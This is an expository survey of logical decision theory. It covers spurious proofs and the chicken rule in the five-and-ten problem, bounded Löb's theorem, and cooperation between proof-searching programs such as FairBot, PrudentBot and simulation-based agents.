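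A spurious proof of 1,500 symbols could still exist, because the refutation built from it could have 2,550 symbols, too long for the guard to cover. It would do no harm, since the agent acts only on proofs of up to 1,000 symbols. A guard of only 1,000 symbols would already exclude any spurious proof that begins by refuting the action, but a guard slightly past 2L excludes short spurious proofs of any kind.

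The commenter endoself objected that the guard length is part of the agent's code, so increasing it may lengthen proofs about the agent and increase L. For some agents, no guard might be long enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the intended proofs don't use the code of `agent()`. In general, the designer needs an upper bound L that still holds after they set the guard length above 2L.

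Whether a long enough guard exists depends on how fast L grows with the guard's length. Suppose L were 900 plus a tenth of the guard length. A guard of 2,400 would make L equal to 1,140, and the refutation would have at most 2,330 symbols, so the guard would cover it. If L were 900 plus half the guard length, 2L would always exceed the guard length by 1,800, so no guard would be long enough.

### Letting the first proofs set the limit

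The designer still has to know L in advance, and no program can calculate a sufficient limit for every world. Slepnev proposed an agent that sets the limit from the proofs it finds:

1. Search for proofs of the form "`agent()` = a implies `world()` = u" until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) = 10^L for a refutation of any action, and take that action if one turns up.
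3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest utility found in step 1.

This agent stops at the first proof it finds for each action, which exposed earlier agents to spurious proofs, but step 2 makes it safe. Suppose that in the choice between 5 and 10, step 1 found a 300-symbol proof that taking the 5 pays 5, and a spurious 400-symbol proof that taking the 10 pays 0. Then L is 400, and the agent looks for refutations of up to 10^400 symbols. The intended proof that taking the 10 pays 10 is far shorter than that, because it needs little more than the code of `world()`, and any proof about `world()` has to be long enough to state a theorem that mentions this code. Combining the intended and spurious proofs gives a refutation of taking the 10 that is well within the limit. The agent would find it and take the 10, so PA would have proved something false. Step 1 therefore can't have found the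 spurious proof. The agent finds the two intended proofs, finds no refutation, and takes the 10.

Readers asked why f has to grow so fast, and whether L + 1 would do. Nesov answered that a guard of L + 1 allows two conflicting proofs about the same action with lengths such as L and L + 10, and the shorter one is no more natural than the longer one. With 10^L, the agent acts on the first proof it finds, and any conflicting proof must be enormously longer. Another reader replied that L + 1 already blocks every spurious proof that starts by refuting the action, and asked for an example of any other kind. Slepnev had none, and agreed that L + 1 should work in practice. The fast growth was mostly for reassurance and made it easier to prove things about the agent. In the example, a guard of 401 symbols would catch a short refutation inside the spurious proof, but would miss a 900-symbol refutation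 that combines the spurious proof with an intended one.

The safety argument fails when the intended proofs are exponentially longer than the spurious ones. If the shortest intended proof about taking the 10 had more than 10^400 symbols, the combined refutation could lie beyond the guard, and the argument would not exclude a spurious proof of 400 symbols. Such differences in length are plausible because spurious proofs don't get much longer when the world gets harder to predict, as Demski and Garrabrant note. Slepnev expected that someone could construct a world that defeats the agent this way but had not found one.

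The argument also depends on how the world program is written, so it may fail for another program that returns the same value. Slepnev accepted this dependence. Two programs can both return 10 and still pose different decision problems, since one of them might return 10 whatever the agent does.

This agent has no timeout in step 1, unlike an agent with a fixed limit. If PA proves no utility for some action, the search never ends.

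### Agents that know their search order

All of these rules add a separate check for refutations. Benson-Tilsen asked whether an agent could avoid spurious proofs just by looking for proofs in a good order. The agent, taken from the five-and-ten derivation, asks an oracle about possible utilities one at a time, in an order that PA can derive from the agent's code. For each action it records the first utility that PA proves, then takes the action with the highest recorded utility.

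For each action, the agent records either the true utility or the first utility it tries. If PA doesn't refute the action, the true utility is the only one PA can prove, so the agent records it. If PA refutes the action, PA can prove every utility, so the agent records the first one it tries.

Ignoring ties, action A dominates action B if A's true utility and the first utility tried for A are both higher than the first utility tried for B. An action is safe if it dominates every action with a higher true utility and no action with a lower true utility dominates it. Benson-Tilsen proves that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

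Suppose the agent first tries a utility of 1 for taking the 5 and a utility of 0 for taking the 10. Taking the 5 dominates taking the 10, because its true utility, 5, and the first utility tried for it, 1, are both higher than the 0 tried for the 10. Taking the 5 is safe, because it dominates the only better action and there is no worse one. Taking the 10 is not safe, because a worse action dominates it, so the agent takes the 5.

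The reason is the same as in the five-and-ten derivation. If PA refuted taking the 10, the agent would record 0 for the 10 and either 1 or 5 for the 5, so it would take the 5. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore refutes taking the 10.

Other orders lead to other choices in the same world:

| First utility tried for the 5 | First utility tried for the 10 | Does taking the 5 dominate? | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
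| 1 | 0 | Yes | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | No, 0 is less than 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | Yes | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | No, the true utility 5 is less than 7 | 10 |

Some orders work here only because they happen to suit these payoffs. An order that works in every world has to start each list at the highest possible utility. Suppose utilities can be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent starts at 60 for one action and 50 for another. In a world where the first action really pays 70 and the second pays 100, the first dominates the second, since 70 and 60 are both higher than 50. The agent therefore takes the first action and gets 70 instead of 100. The same thing can happen whenever the lowest starting point is below 100, because a suboptimal action can have a true utility between that starting point and the best payoff. If every list starts at 100, no true utility is higher than any starting point, so no action dominates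 another and the safe action is the best one.

When utilities have no upper limit, the agent can start by asking whether each action yields "infinity", a made-up value higher than any real payoff. PA can prove that an action yields infinity only by proving that the agent doesn't take it. An agent that asks this first and then takes the action with the highest recorded value is following a form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only strategy that guarantees these agents the best result.

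Benson-Tilsen later found a more general argument that does not depend on search order. Take any agent that learns about the world only by asking the oracle which utilities PA proves for each action, and that halts whatever the answers are. Suppose it would take the 5 whenever PA proved that it does not take the 10. This is provable in PA from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove that the agent does not take the 10. The agent therefore takes the 5, and would do so even if the 10 were raised to a million. An agent that does as well as possible in every simple world must therefore take any action it learns PA has refuted, and must otherwise take the action with the highest proved utility. It can choose only the order in which it checks the actions.

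The argument works only if PA proves a utility for each action, so it doesn't extend to worlds in which several agents consult oracles about each other. In such worlds, PA may be unable to prove what any action leads to.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with this conclusion, because an agent that plays chicken makes sure its reasoning can't reveal what it will do, which seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen suspected that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs can't avoid this, and took that as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about those consequences.

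It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. If PA is sound, the rule never applies, so it looks like dead code. But deleting it changes what PA can prove about the agent, and the proof that leads to the 5 may then succeed. The agent would have to understand this to see why it should keep the rule.

The rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities either. In the discussion under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017), abramdemski thought the rule was useful for such agents, since an agent that takes any action it can rule out never has to condition on an event of probability zero. Benson-Tilsen was less confident because, in one framework for assigning probabilities to whole theories, taking every action that has probability zero may only raise its probability to an infinitesimal,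 a quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number. Demski and Garrabrant add that well-defined counterfactuals need not be reasonable. An agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* claims that spurious proofs can get around the chicken rule. An agent might always picture the number it is about to choose, and never picture one at any other time. Before proving anything about its choice, it might use brain scans to prove that it will picture a 5. If it took the 10, it would have pictured a 10, so assuming it takes the 10 leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. According to the post, the rule doesn't help because the agent has proved something only about a correlate of its choice.

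This objection doesn't defeat the rule in the forms described above. If "the agent takes the 10" leads to a contradiction, one more line proves that the agent does not take the 10. An oracle would report that refutation, and a guard that searches proofs slightly longer than the spurious one would find it. The objection does work against an agent that applies the rule only to refutations it notices. It is harder to answer the post's broader complaint that the rule avoids one contradiction but gives no method for constructing counterfactuals.

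### Doing without the rule

One reply is that the agent doesn't need a separate chicken rule if the list of possible outcomes is finite. Slepnev's post on modal fixed points shows this in provability logic, which studies statements built with □. In the simplest case, the agent's action is a sentence A, which is either true or false, and the agent wants another sentence O to be true. It follows the rule

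A ↔ □(A → O),

so A is true exactly when PA proves that A implies O. If O is the same sentence as A, the proof is trivial, and both are true. If O is "not A", the agent should make A false. In that case "A implies not A" just means "not A", so A is true exactly when PA refutes it. A sound system can't refute a true sentence, so A is false, and O is true again.

Given several actions and a finite list of outcomes, the agent finds every provable statement of the form "this action implies this outcome" and takes the action paired with the best outcome. Slepnev's first proof-searching agent chose the same way, except that this agent considers proofs of every length. According to *Troll Bridge*, this type of agent eliminates spurious counterfactuals in problems like the five-and-ten.

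The chicken rule is still implicit, as abramdemski pointed out in a comment on Slepnev's post. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would choose it. Benson-Tilsen's agent gets the same protection by trying the highest utilities first.

Slepnev originally stated that this agent would find no spurious proofs. Another commenter, Benya_Fallenstein, showed that it can find harmless ones. Suppose the only payoffs are 5 and 10, and the agent prefers taking the 10 when two actions are paired with equally good outcomes. PA proves that taking the 10 pays 10, the best outcome on the list. It can therefore prove that the agent takes the 10, which makes "taking the 5 pays 10" provable too. The agent finds this spurious statement but still takes the 10 because of its tie-breaking rule. So either the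 agent gets the best possible outcome or it finds no spurious proofs. This also weakens the complaint about self-knowledge, because here PA proves what the agent will do and the agent still chooses well.

Provability logic also has a practical advantage. A program can decide whether any given statement in it is provable, so an ordinary computer can work out what these agents do in a world described in the same logic, even though the agents are defined as consulting an oracle. This no longer works with infinitely many possible outcomes, and abramdemski suggested that the agent would then have to search for a limited time and take the action with the highest proven utility. Arguments of this sort about agents with limited search need the bounded form of Löb's theorem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives that theorem from a weaker assumption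 about how long a proof the system needs to show that a given proof exists. The earlier derivation assumed that this length grows linearly with the length of the given proof, while the new one allows polynomial growth.

Neither version ensures that the surviving proofs describe what an action would lead to. Suppose taking the 5 pays 5, and taking the 10 pays 10 unless PA refutes taking the 10, in which case it pays nothing. An agent with the chicken rule would take the 10 if PA refuted it, so a sound PA doesn't, and taking the 10 should pay 10. But the agent takes the 5, because PA proves that taking the 10 pays 0. If this statement is provable, the agent compares 0 with 5, so it would take the 10 only if PA refuted doing so, which would trigger the chicken rule. In that case taking the 10 pays 0. The statement therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

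The version without an explicit rule also takes the 5. Both agents can only imagine taking the 10 in a case where PA has proved that they won't. One could object that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent as well as on what the agent does. But Eisenstat's example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows the same weakness, and its world program doesn't mention such proofs. In that example PA proves only the wrong payoff, so a rule that works by comparing two conflicting proofs has no second proof to compare.

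### Being shown a proof of what you will do

The same defiance is also useful outside formal models. Nesov's *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024) considers an AI capable enough to predict your behaviour and show you a formal proof, which you can check step by step, of what you are about to do. Nesov argues that this still doesn't let the AI decide for you, because you can ignore the proof and do something else. If you would do that, no one ever actually shows you a valid proof of the predicted action. If you defer to such proofs, which Nesov calls "no way to live", they do become the reason for what you do.

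Commenters found several gaps in the argument. One pointed out that the proof was wrong if you don't do what it says, and that people often believe they can ignore an influence when they can't. A person's action depends on many inputs besides the proof, and a superintelligence could arrange those so that showing the proof has the intended effect. Nesov accepted the first point as central to the argument, since your decision is what makes the proof wrong.

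Another commenter suggested that the AI could work backwards, looking for a proof P which shows that you will do a certain thing when shown P, and which is persuasive enough that you do it. No valid P exists for someone who reliably does the opposite of any such prediction, but one might exist for someone who gives in to certain arguments. The commenter added that the AI doesn't need to show you the proof. It could compute what you have to hear in order to choose what it wants, and tell you only that. A policy of defying proofs doesn't protect you against this, because you never see the proof.

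A third commenter accepted that the decision would still formally be yours, but didn't see the use of that if something else controls the context in which you make it. Another compared this to putting a kettle on a stove, which controls whether the water boils without directing the individual molecules.

Nesov replied that manipulation strong enough to determine the result changes the person so much that the outcome no longer shows what they would have decided. This saves the claim by restricting it to people who haven't been manipulated too heavily, so one needs a way to tell persuading a person from replacing them. Nesov suggested ideas, such as a "membrane" that determines which influences may reach a person, but gave no definition. One commenter asked why the argument wouldn't also count against ordinary advice from other people. Someone who repeats whatever a cult leader says is still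 choosing to obey, and can stop. Nesov acknowledged that the post lacked a prerequisite explaining these ideas.

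## Cooperation between agents that each stop searching at a limit

A proof about another agent can be as awkward as a proof about oneself, because the other agent's action may depend on what the first agent proves. The standard example is a one-round prisoner's dilemma between two programs that read each other's code. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

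CliqueBot can cooperate safely because it cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) find this too brittle in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, since CliqueBot defects against an opponent that behaves exactly as it does but has different code. Looser tests of the opponent's code take little computation but are easy to fool. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) mentions a tournament in which many entries cooperated if they saw a string that amounted to a promise to cooperate, but a defector could include the same string.

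FairBot looks at what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. The version with a limit works like this:

```
def fairbot(k, opponent):
    if some proof of at most k symbols shows that
            opponent cooperates with fairbot(k):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Like Slepnev's agent, FairBot(k) always finishes. A limit on the number of lines would not guarantee this, since a line can be any length. If the proof system is sound, FairBot(k) never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

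### Why two copies seem bound to defect

Suppose FairBot(k) plays against its own copy. Each program cooperates only if it first proves that the other cooperates. Such a proof would seem to have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which would exceed any finite limit. Both searches would then run out, and both programs would defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and around 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

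It is wrong for large k. When the searches have no limit, mutual cooperation follows from Löb's theorem, as Slepnev first showed. Barasz and colleagues extend the argument to two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. From the code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Since a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, PA also proves that if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

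This argument fails when the proof search has a length limit. Let p be the statement that FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy. Löb's theorem applies only if PA proves □p → p, where the proof of p may have any length. But FairBot(k) doesn't check proofs longer than k, so its code only guarantees □ₖp → p. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a blog post by Critch, points out that this weaker statement isn't enough to apply the theorem.

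Proving □ₖφ → φ for a single value of k can't be enough to establish φ, because PA proves □ₖφ → φ for every statement φ, even a false one. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ, and the implication follows. If it has none, PA can prove that by checking every string of at most k symbols, and the implication again follows. For example, PA proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols, then 0 = 1". A bounded theorem that required only this premise would therefore prove that 0 = 1. To avoid this, one has to prove the premise for all large k at once.

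### Löb's theorem with a limit

Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, does this. Let S be the proof system, p(k) a formula about a number k, and f an increasing computable function that gives the limit for each k. Suppose that, for some number k₁,

S ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is a number k₂ such that

S ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

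How fast f must grow depends on e(n), the number of symbols S needs to show that a given proof of n symbols exists. In general, f(k) must outgrow e(O(lg k)), where lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k and O(lg k) stands for any constant multiple of it. Critch and colleagues restate the theorem for the case in which e(n) is a multiple of n, where the condition becomes f(k) ≻ O(lg k).

They define this notation to mean that f(k) exceeds some positive multiple of lg k once k is large. Taken literally, this definition is too weak. Let p(k) be "k = k and 0 = 1", which takes at least lg k symbols to write, and let f(k) be half of lg k. No proof of p(k) fits under the limit, and S can prove this, so the premise holds for a false statement. Instead, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of lg k. FairBot's limit, f(k) = k, easily meets this condition.

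The proof uses the self-referential sentence ψ(k), "If this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g(k) is a limit somewhat smaller than f(k). The table shows what follows if ψ(k) has such a proof.

| Step | What follows | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S proves ψ(k) | at most g(k) |
| 2 | S proves "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", which is what ψ(k) says | a multiple of lg k more |
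| 3 | S proves that ψ(k) has such a proof, by checking the one from step 1 | e(g(k)) |
| 4 | S proves p(k), from steps 2 and 3 | g(k) + e(g(k)) + a multiple of lg k |
| 5 | p(k) is true, by the premise of the theorem | the total in step 4 must be at most f(k) |

So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. ψ(k) is this same statement, so the reasoning proves ψ(k). It covers all large k at once, so written out in S it has some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular k means writing k down, which adds only a constant multiple of lg k symbols. For large k, the resulting proof has fewer than g(k) symbols. ψ(k) therefore has a proof of the required length, and p(k) follows, with the self-reference in ψ(k) allowing a single finite argument to replace the endless regress.

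For FairBot, let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and f(k) = k. S can prove from the code that FairBot(k) would cooperate if p(k) had a proof of at most k symbols, so the premise holds. The theorem then implies that FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. This confirms Slepnev's tentative answer about the program that searches up to a limit for a proof that it returns 1.

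### How large the limit must be

The argument requires that the proof of ψ(k) have at most g(k) symbols, and that g(k) plus the symbols used for checking come to at most k. Suppose N is 10,000, writing k into the proof adds 50 symbols per binary digit of k, and e(n) is 20n. If k is a million, which has 20 binary digits, the proof of ψ(k) takes 11,000 symbols. Checking it takes 220,000 and the remaining steps take about 1,000, so the total is about 232,000, well below k. If k is 100,000, the total is about 229,000, which exceeds k, so the argument fails. With these invented numbers, the argument works from about k = 230,000 upwards.

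The threshold is very sensitive to e(n). Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is a multiple of n. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* makes the weaker assumption that e(n) is polynomial, and proves a bound of degree 16 for one system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions. If e(n) were n¹⁶ in the example, the threshold would be about 10⁶⁹. The true threshold could be far lower, since the bound is only an upper limit on how long checking takes.

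Nobody has calculated the threshold for a specific pair of programs. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two explicit programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. He also asks for a proof of what he calls internal domination in a specific system. The argument takes place inside S, so the limit f(k) must outgrow the number of symbols needed, and S must be able to prove that it does.

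The theorem does not cover values of k below the threshold. When k is very small, the programs certainly defect, because a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and the statement that the opponent cooperates is already longer than FairBot(10)'s limit. Between these very small values and the threshold, raising k might not have a steady effect, because it changes the programs themselves as well as the maximum length of the proofs they search. A slightly larger limit could allow a proof about the old FairBot that does not apply to the new one.

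### Stevens's objection

In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, a response to a preprint by Critch (2016), Stevens (2016) accepts that the theorem may be true but doubts that it has any implications for programs we can run.

The axioms of PA have nonstandard models, unintended interpretations that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. One of these extra numbers can code something that counts as a proof in the model but that we would see as infinitely long. Stevens notes that an agent reasoning in PA can't tell which model it is in. The threshold might then be a nonstandard number, in which case two FairBots with any ordinary limit would time out.

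The objection confuses what S proves with what we prove about S. In Stevens's own statement of the theorem, "there is a threshold" stands outside the ⊢ sign, so it is a claim about ordinary numbers, and only the statement after ⊢ belongs to PA. FairBot(k) doesn't have to work inside a model, since it checks finite strings. And if k is an ordinary number, nonstandard proofs can't fall within the limit, because in any model every number below an ordinary number is also ordinary.

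In the 2022 version of the theorem, Critch and colleagues state explicitly that the threshold is a natural number. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves, in the proof checker Lean, that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some natural number. The proof settles Stevens's worry for this system, although the threshold may still be too large to be practical.

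### Other opponents and other limits

For every k, FairBot(k) defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because a sound system has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, once k is large enough to allow the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* reports that two FairBots with different limits, FairBot(m) and FairBot(n), also cooperate for all large m and n, provided each adds a small allowance for the size of the opponent's code. Without the allowance, a large difference between the limits could prevent cooperation. If n takes more than m symbols to write down, FairBot(m) can't state within its limit that FairBot(n) cooperates, so it defects. FairBot(n) then can't prove that FairBot(m) cooperates, because that is false, so it defects too, however long it searches.

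RaifBot, which defects only if it proves that its opponent will defect, defects against its own copy when both have a large proof-length limit. With a small limit, it cooperates even with DefectBot. Critch and colleagues compare RaifBot to an institution that cooperates only because it doesn't understand its counterpart well enough to predict defection. If two such institutions open their records to each other, predictions of defection can become self-fulfilling.

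In 2022, Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when FairBot meets RaifBot with the same limit k. By symmetry, the programs should take opposite actions, but an ordinary proof system might treat the two actions differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* uses a system in which swapping the symbols for cooperation and defection turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two searches then succeed or fail together, so one program cooperates and the other defects. Because FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates for every k.

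Löb's theorem can also produce unexpected defection. IndignationBot, which Critch and colleagues call DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". For large k, it defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot. A proof that IndignationBot defects would make the premise "I cooperate" false and the whole implication true, so IndignationBot would find that proof and defect. Its defection therefore follows from being provable, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it is provable for large k. No proof of the implication seems possible against CooperateBot, and Critch and colleagues present mutual cooperation as the answer to an easy exercise, but the same argument applies there. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* had already reported the defection against CooperateBot, and the Lean development proves it for all opponents. The proof that IndignationBot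 acts on is spurious in the same sense as in the five-and-ten problem.

Another of Critch and colleagues' programs cooperates if it proves that "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If it found a proof within the limit that it defects, the implication would be vacuously true and it would cooperate. Like the chicken rule, this makes the program do the opposite of what such a proof concludes. For large k it cooperates with its copy and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it.

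### When cooperation depends on a failed search

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it would score 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. When proof searches have no limits, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself.

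The second test needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. PA can't prove that such a search fails, since that would prove PA consistent. PrudentBot therefore runs this test in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means their actions depend only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements concern what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler programs. An algorithm can work out how any two modal agents will play. Barasz and colleagues proved their results for unlimited searches and wrote that versions with limited searches would behave the same way with the right parameters. But in 2022, Critch and colleagues found it unclear whether existing logic was enough to establish bounded versions of all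 these agents.

The 2026 Lean results show that they had reason to doubt it. The results include a PrudentBot that runs both tests in one system, S, with one limit, k. To cooperate with its copy, it needs a proof of at most k symbols that the copy defects against DefectBot. But the copy defects there only because its own k-symbol search fails, and the ContrarianBot example showed that a search can fail without there being a proof of that failure within the same limit.

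The required length of the proof depends on how briefly S can prove its own consistency up to a given length. For each n, S can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that this takes at least nᵋ symbols for some positive ε, but *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports no known answer to whether about n symbols are enough. If more are needed, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and against its own copy. The table gives the outcomes when all programs have the same large limit, with the row program's action first. Where a cell has two entries, the first applies if the proof of failure doesn't fit within the limit, and the second if it does.

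| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | RaifBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | D, D or C, C |
| RaifBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D or D, D |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D or C, C | D, C or D, D | D, D or C, C |

Programs other than PrudentBot have this problem too. One example is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's code is RaifBot's, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search fails. FairBot may be unable to prove in time that the program cooperates, and would then defect.

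Running PrudentBot's second search in a stronger system, as in the original design, would probably fix it. An axiom that S is consistent gives a short proof that the search for a falsehood fails, whatever the limit on that search. The designer could also give the second search a longer limit. Adding limits to a modal agent takes more than replacing each □ with □ₖ. The bounded form of Löb's theorem is enough when cooperation depends only on successful searches, as it does for FairBot, but the relative lengths of the two searches also matter when cooperation depends on a failed search.

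### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter route to provable cooperation, which Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) presents. The lemma says:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, suggests reading x as "everyone in the group cooperates". The premise then describes a group whose members all cooperate once they can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would be enough to bring it about. The proof takes six lines:

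1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x becomes a proof of "□x → x" by adding line 1.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), because line 4 is provable.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch counts about 18 lines for the route that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor's proof needs no special sentence like ψ, because x already has the self-referring form. It also doesn't require S to be able to check an arbitrary supposed proof, which was the resource-intensive step in the bounded theorem. Line 2 only adds a few symbols to the supposed proof, and line 5 only requires S to check one particular proof.

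For two players, the corresponding program cooperates if it can prove that "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". Let A stand for the program's cooperation and B for the opponent's, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) observes that without limits, this program is equivalent to FairBot. If A holds, then "□A → B" is provable. A is equivalent to a statement that something is provable, so if A is true, PA can prove A and can also prove that A is provable. Combining this with "□A → B" gives a proof of B. Conversely, any proof of B immediately gives a proof of "□A → B". So the program cooperates exactly when B is provable.

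Payor came to doubt that the method avoids Löb's theorem in any deep way. Payor (2023), in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, proves the theorem itself by the same method. He also complains that the Löbian argument is a poor model of choice, because he wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) defends the new condition as easier to reason about, although the resulting behaviour is the same. It represents provability as a diagram of possible worlds and needs a chain of two worlds to show that two copies cooperate, compared with four for the original FairBot.

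With limits, the program may behave differently. Suppose it cooperates if it finds a proof of at most l symbols that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most s symbols, my opponent cooperates". Suppose also that the opponent is DefectBot and that l is large enough for a proof to check every string of at most s symbols. If one of those strings proves that the program cooperates, then it does cooperate, because S is sound. If none does, S can prove this within l symbols. The "if" part of the statement is then provably false, which makes the whole statement vacuously true, so the program finds the proof and cooperates. In both cases it cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0.

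Without limits, the loophole is closed because PA can't prove that a statement has no proof of any length. A bounded version has to keep l below the length at which S can rule out proofs of s symbols. That length again depends on how short S's proof of its own consistency can be. In the comments on the 2023 post, Critch proposed a bounded lemma with a long outer proof and a short inner one, but he had not yet worked out the lengths.

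### Letting the limit grow with the search

Payor suggested a different arrangement in the same discussion. The program goes through proof lengths i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a final limit k. At each length, it looks for a proof of at most i symbols that

"if my cooperation has a proof of at most i + C symbols, my opponent cooperates",

where C is a fixed constant. It cooperates as soon as it finds one, and defects if it reaches k without success.

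The extra C symbols are meant to account for the opponent's position. If the program finds an i-symbol proof, it cooperates, and Payor thinks that proving this takes only a constant number of steps more than i. An opponent that searches slightly further can therefore confirm that the program cooperates. The extra symbols would also close the loophole. Suppose an i-symbol proof showed that the program's cooperation had no proof of i + C symbols. The program would cooperate because of that proof, so its cooperation would have a proof of i + C symbols, and S would have proved something false.

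Payor claims that two such programs cooperate if both final limits are large enough, and that both defect otherwise. He also claims that such a program cooperates with an ordinary FairBot. He gives no proof, and the constant allowance looks too small. Proving that the program cooperates requires proving that the i-symbol proof exists, which takes e(i) symbols. Even on Critch's assumption, e(i) is a multiple of i. An allowance that grows with i, such as e(i) + C, would fit the argument better. If the allowance is too small, the safety argument no longer rules out vacuous cooperation with a defector.

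Payor himself was unhappy with another feature, the program's assumption that its opponent will always be able to prove that it cooperates, whatever the opponent is considering at the time. He thought this assumption was too strong and likely to cause unnecessary defection.

### Simulating the opponent with a random stop

One can also leave proofs out altogether and run the opponent's code. Two programs that both do this would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that sometimes acts without looking:

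```
def simulator(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(simulator)    # run the opponent and copy its move
```

The probability ε works as a random timeout. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation has a chance ε of stopping the chain of simulations. The last simulation returns "cooperate", the one above copies it, and so on up to the real players, so both always cooperate. If ε is 0.01, the average chain contains 99 simulations, and about one chain in 150 contains more than 500. If the program instead defected with probability ε, every level would copy the defection and both real players would defect.

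Unlike FairBot, the simulator can be exploited slightly, because it cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time. DefectBot therefore averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. This is well below the 2 that a cooperative program gets, so nobody gains by replacing a cooperative program with DefectBot. With these payoffs, this holds whenever ε is less than one half.

Levine reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust than the Löbian approach. Oesterheld also argued that simulation takes less computing. FairBot, as written, takes time exponential in k. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If FairBot tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first, both copies would finish in a fraction of a second. This saves time only if the designer has guessed which proof will be needed, and a program with unfamiliar code would need a different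 proof. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed an implementation that used heuristic proof search as an open problem.

Simulation has its own drawbacks. If an opponent runs for a year, the simulator must run for a year too, and if the opponent never halts, neither does the simulator, except in the 1% of cases when it skips the simulation. A proof search can finish sooner, because a slow program's output may have a short proof.

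Adding more players makes the problem harder. With three simulators, each run that doesn't stop at once starts two new simulations, one for each of the other players. If they all use independent random numbers and ε is 0.01, each run starts 1.98 new simulations on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so the probability q that it ever finishes satisfies q = 0.01 + 0.99q². The correct solution is the smaller one, about 0.01, so roughly 99% of runs never end. Payor's lemma doesn't have this problem with groups, but it applies only to agents who all use the required condition.

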